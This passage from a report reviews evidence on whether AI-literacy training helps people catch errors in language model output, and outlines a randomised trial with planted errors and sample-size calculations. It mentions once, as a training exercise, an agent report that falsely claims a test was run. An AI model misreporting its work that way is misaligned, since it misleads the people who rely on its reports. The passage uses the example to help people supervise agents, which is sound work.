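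Tests also need new questions when the tools change. Staff at Auburn University added three questions about agents to Finney and colleagues' study, and on each one, fewer than half of the students answered correctly. Verí found no validated test of all the skills a person needs to supervise an agent. A trainer whose participants use agents can test them by planting an error in an agent's report, such as a claim that the agent ran a test when its log shows that it didn't.

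A test can also be too easy to show what participants have gained. GLAT is most precise for people somewhat below the average of its student sample, so researchers who have just taken a course may score near the top. Someone who scored 18 out of 20 before the course can gain at most two points. For the planted errors, the trainer can try the test on three or four colleagues first, then replace most of the errors that all of them catch. The trainer should recheck any error that nobody catches, because the summary may be defensible.

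Participants talk to colleagues who will take the course next month, so even good items become less useful as tests. The trainer can alternate two sets of 20 outputs between groups and replace a few items each time.

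## Finding out whether the training changes behaviour

A participant who catches eight of ten planted errors on the day of the course may still paste an unchecked summary into a grant proposal a month later. Another participant who does check summaries may have picked up the habit from a colleague. Finding out what the course contributed requires comparing its participants with similar people who haven't taken it.

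No published randomised trial appears to have made that comparison with working researchers or doctoral students. The nearest evidence comes from school pupils, undergraduates and physicians.

### Two studies with school pupils

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* compared 76 pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. All were 13 to 15 years old and went to the same French school. The workshop explained how models generate text and why they go wrong. In small groups, the pupils then predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

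Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils weren't told that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| Outcome | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
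| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference for complete prompts could easily be due to chance, but the other three were statistically significant. The largest effect was on follow-up questions, at 0.8 standard deviations.

These pupils did behave differently, which a confidence survey can't show. But the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop and then missed the test. The analysis allowed for several answers from the same pupil but not for similarities between classmates, which makes the small difference in final scores less certain. The study also didn't cover checking facts against outside sources, the skill researchers need most.

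Puppart and Aru (2025) got a less encouraging result in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned 36 final-year pupils in Estonia to read one of two texts. The longer one explained next-token prediction, showed screenshots of ChatGPT's mistakes and gave advice on using ChatGPT. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading it. The control text only introduced ChatGPT and took about a minute to read.

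The pupils then worked through eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong. Pupils could use ChatGPT's answer or choose a different one from a list.

| Outcome | Longer text | Control text | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% | −7 (−27 to 13) |
| Rejected right answers | 36.8% | 19.1% | 18 (2 to 33) |

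The confidence intervals follow from the published averages and standard deviations. The study's title is too strong. With only 36 pupils, the text could have reduced over-reliance by as much as 27 points or increased it by as much as 13. There is better evidence that the text made pupils reject right answers, which Puppart and Aru call *under-reliance*.

Even that result may partly reflect the study's design. Pupils could work on a puzzle for as long as they liked before deciding whether to use ChatGPT's answer, but if they said no, the list they then chose from left that answer out. So a pupil who rejected a correct answer and then solved the puzzle could no longer choose it. Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who had read the longer text in under 30 seconds, which removed careless readers from only one group.

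The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their different results, and we can't tell which of them mattered. The French pupils had two hours and practised on a real chatbot, while the Estonian pupils read for a few minutes. When the French pupils had doubts, they could add information or ask again, but the Estonian pupils could only accept or reject a fixed answer. Noticing that a question lacks information may also be easier than finding a mistake in a chain of reasoning.

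The French workshop did not significantly improve pupils' ability to tell complete prompts from incomplete ones (d′ was 0.53, compared with 0.28 in the control group; p = 0.15). It does seem to have helped them judge whether the chatbot's response was correct when they used the suggested prompt. The Estonian study found no sign of such a gain, since pupils who read the longer text rejected more right answers than the control group without clearly rejecting more wrong ones.

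### Physicians with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to write prompts and evaluate output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

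Physicians with sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

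The scores are averages over all six cases, including the three with sound recommendations. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the physicians lost about 28 points on those cases.

The trial can't show that the course failed, because it had no untrained physicians for comparison. They might have lost the same 14 points, or 25. A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also recruited only people with AI training. The first trial does show that physicians were still vulnerable to bad advice after 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation.

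### What students say they do

A news release from the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya in Spain, *Providing AI training leads to more critical and ethical use by university students*, makes a stronger claim than the study behind it. For that study, *Challenges of generative Artificial Intelligence in higher education*, Romeu Fontanillas, Romero Carbonell and colleagues (2025) surveyed 929 students on the same online digital skills course in two successive semesters. In the second semester, the university added reading material on generative AI and a graded debate about a student who had submitted AI-generated work.

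The 686 students from the first semester rated their familiarity with generative AI at 3.12 out of 5 on average, and the 243 from the second rated theirs at 3.57. When asked for three elements of ethical and responsible use, 28 per cent of the first group mentioned critical analysis or cross-checking, compared with 45 per cent of the second.

Nobody measured whether the students cross-checked anything. Students who have just taken part in a graded debate on responsible AI use will probably mention checking when asked about it in a questionnaire. The survey was voluntary, and the response rate fell from 21 to 11 per cent between the semesters. The study is reasonable evidence that students remembered the lesson, but it can't show that they used AI more critically.

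*FOURCHAT* (Bravo-Duarte, Villajos and Soriano, 2026) compared 111 students who took a practical course on ChatGPT with 39 who did not, and asked them directly about checking. Reported checking rose among those who took the course and fell among the others. The groups came from different classes, with average ages of 19 and 21, and the results again rely on students' descriptions of their own behaviour.

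Such descriptions can be too favourable. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6 per cent of students endorsed verification, but fewer reported getting better at judging whether an output was accurate.

### Which part of the training does the work

The French workshop combined explanation with practice, so it can't show which of them helped. No study cited here compares the two directly, but there is some evidence on explanations, warnings and changes to the tool.

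The Estonian study comes closest to testing explanation by itself. Pupils who read the text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works, but reading it had no clear effect on how many wrong answers they accepted. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text reduced over-reliance. In one, by Morrill and Noetel, people read about AI for five minutes. In the other, Chiang and Yin warned people that a model performed worse on unfamiliar data.

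A third experiment gave people a reason to treat some uses of ChatGPT differently from others. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues randomly assigned Australian adults to an animation, a set of images or a control group. People who saw the animation or the images were less inclined to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions, and just as willing to ask lower-risk ones. The experiment measured participants' intentions, which they did not have to act on.

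The role-playing game tested by Fan and colleagues made people harder to persuade, which is a different outcome from accepting fewer false statements.

General warnings about AI mistakes have worked poorly in experiments. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, report that the disclaimer failed in a randomised trial on clinical decisions. TRR 318's *Study published: Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images using increasingly unreliable AI advice. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

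A likely reason is that the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer. It can make people trust all answers less, but it doesn't help them choose which ones to check. With a specific warning, such as "The summary may leave out the comparison group", they know what to check.

Changes to the tool can provide that kind of help at the right moment. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which explanations from an AI system increased people's trust in its suggestions, whether right or wrong. Showing sources worked better, because it encouraged people to accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." also reduced over-reliance, though the effect depended on the wording. A university can't redesign a commercial chatbot, but it can buy one that links each claim to a passage in a source.

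How easily people can check AI output probably matters too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to confirm independently.

Paying people to be accurate has a limited effect. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong. Payment raised the accuracy of participants with AI from 9 to 16 per cent, but those without AI reached 27 per cent without payment.

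On this evidence, a course designer should give most of the time to practice and replace general warnings with specific ones. However, the evidence for practice comes largely from one study that did not randomise its participants.

### Knowing what to do and doing it

The physicians had learned to evaluate AI output critically, but bad recommendations still misled them when they had about 12 minutes per case. The Estonian pupils had no time limit. Those who read the longer text reported knowing more but spent about as long on each decision as the others (1.56 minutes compared with 1.64), so their new knowledge didn't seem to make them deliberate more.

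Telling people to slow down may not be enough either. Pupils who took longer accepted fewer wrong answers (correlation −0.41) but also rejected more right ones (correlation 0.35). Neither study varied the time available, so they can't show how much of the problem is due to time pressure.

But people can't check well without knowing what to look for. The Estonian pupils rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times but found the right answer themselves only 22 times. In the French study, pupils who had not attended the workshop scored 4.3 points lower (out of 20) when they replaced a complete prompt than when they accepted it. Pupils who had attended showed no such drop.

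Knowledge of the subject may protect people more than knowledge of AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
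|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When given a wrong suggestion, the most experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. They had the skill to read a mammogram but didn't always use it.

*What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a review of the skills that researchers need, found more support for subject expertise and oversight of output (a count of 123) than for technical knowledge of AI (16). These counts reflect what the literature recommends and don't show which skill prevents more errors.

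The two arguments are compatible, because a researcher needs both the knowledge to recognise an overclaim in a summary and the habit of opening the article before the deadline. A course can build that habit into existing work, for example by having participants add a page number beside each claim as they write.

### A trial an institution could run

A research institute can borrow the planted errors from the physician trial and add the untrained comparison group that it lacked.

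1. **Recruit whole research groups.** Colleagues who share an office will share what they learn, so randomising individuals would let the training leak into the comparison group. The invitation can describe a study of how researchers write with AI. Puppart and Aru similarly told pupils that they were studying motivation, and revealed the real purpose afterwards. An ethics committee has to approve this, and group leaders should never see individual results.
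2. **Randomise.** The organisers pair groups of similar size from similar fields, and a computer picks one group from each pair to take the course now. The other joins a waiting list and takes it after the final measurement. This is fairer than refusing the course to half the institute, and makes it easier to recruit them.
3. **Set a realistic task.** Each participant has 40 minutes to write a one-page briefing from eight summaries by a language model, with the original articles available. One summary contains a planted error that matters to the briefing, and the other seven are sound. Participants mark each summary "used", "corrected" or "rejected", so that anyone who checks a sound summary can still use it.
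4. **Measure twice.** Participants do the task two weeks after the course and again after three months, with new articles each time. Those on the waiting list do it at the same times.
5. **Score without knowing who took the course.** The main outcome is whether the planted error appears in the briefing after three months. The second is the share of sound summaries that the participant rejected. The organisers should decide in advance how large a rise in needless rejection they would accept.

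The briefings should never leave the study, and participants should learn about the planted error as soon as the last group has finished.

Recording whether participants opened the articles also helps. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people who worked with a language model that supplied planted misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the initial reading. Such records can show whether a course changed how people work, even if too few of them caught the error to give a clear result.

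Measuring needless rejections is essential because most of a good model's answers are correct, so readers have many chances to reject a correct one. If a model gave 100 answers, five of them wrong, and the Estonian percentages applied, the longer text would prevent about 0.4 wrong acceptances and cause about 17 needless rejections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, but a trial that counted only wrong acceptances would make the longer text look like a success.

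People also reject correct suggestions outside the laboratory. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), students used ChatGPT while solving quiz problems. In 46 conversations, they ignored a correct suggestion and then got the answer wrong, and in 13 they followed an incorrect one. These counts depend on how often ChatGPT was right, so the trial should report rates.

Organisers can test the effect of time pressure by giving half of each research group 20 minutes for the task and the other half 40. In the waiting-list design, the comparison ends when the second half of the institute takes the course, so organisers cannot use it to find out whether the training's effect lasts a year.

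### How many people the trial needs

Suppose that half of untrained researchers would accept the planted error, and that the institute wants to detect a fall to 35 per cent. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, is:

n per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent risk of finding an effect that isn't there. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 per cent *power*, which is its chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With these proportions:

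n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.15² ≈ 167

This assumes that every participant is independent. Members of a research group share habits and a supervisor, so ten people from one group provide less information than ten strangers. The *intraclass correlation* measures this similarity, from 0 if colleagues are no more alike than strangers to 1 if they all behave identically. With m people per group, the required number grows by the *design effect*:

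Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

For groups of ten and a correlation of 0.05, this is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, which raises the number per arm to about 242.

| Intraclass correlation | People per arm | Groups of ten per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 167 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 242 | 25 |
| 0.10 | 317 | 32 |

Some participants will leave or stop replying within three months. If each group of ten loses two people, the design effect falls to 1.35 and 225 people per arm need to complete the trial. The trial would therefore have to start with 29 groups per arm, or 580 people in total.

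Few institutes can recruit so many on their own. An institute with 20 groups of ten could reliably detect only a fall from 50 to about 27 per cent or lower, which is probably more than a half-day course can achieve. It would do better to join several other institutes that use the same course and task, and randomise within each institute.

Finding out which part of the course works takes far more people. If explanation alone reduced acceptance to 42 per cent and adding practice reduced it to 35 per cent, a trial comparing these two versions would need about 755 people per arm, before allowing for groups. An option that needs fewer people is to compare versions on many short outputs per person, as in the end-of-course test, and keep the full trial for the version that does best.

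### What an institution can learn from its own papers

An institution that can't run a trial can still audit reference lists before submission. This protects the papers but is a poor measure of whether the training works. Suppose an institute submits 500 papers a year with 40 references each. The two published estimates for biomedical papers, 27 and 1.5 invented references per 10,000, imply 54 or three invented references a year. If the true number is three, a fall to one or two after training could easily be chance.

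A clean reference list also doesn't show that anyone read the articles. Once researchers know about the audit, they may run their references through a detector and do no other checking. If a librarian corrects the list before submission, the published list will look fine even if the researchers never learned to check it.

Auditing claims is a more direct test of what the course teaches. Each year, the institute could draw 200 cited claims at random from its draft papers and have a specialist compare each one with its source. At ten minutes per claim, this would take about 33 hours. If 20 per cent of the claims went beyond their sources, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points, so the audit could detect a large improvement but not a small one. Some of the overclaims will come from the researchers rather than a chatbot, because people also exaggerate their sources.

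Other figures are harder to interpret. A course that encourages honesty may increase the number of papers that disclose AI use, even if actual use stays the same. Corrections and retractions take years and depend on somebody noticing the error.

All these figures may also improve because the tools improve. If every department takes the course in the same month, nobody can separate the effect of the course from the effect of better tools. An institute that has to spread its courses over a year anyway can randomise the order of departments and compare those that have taken the course with those still waiting.
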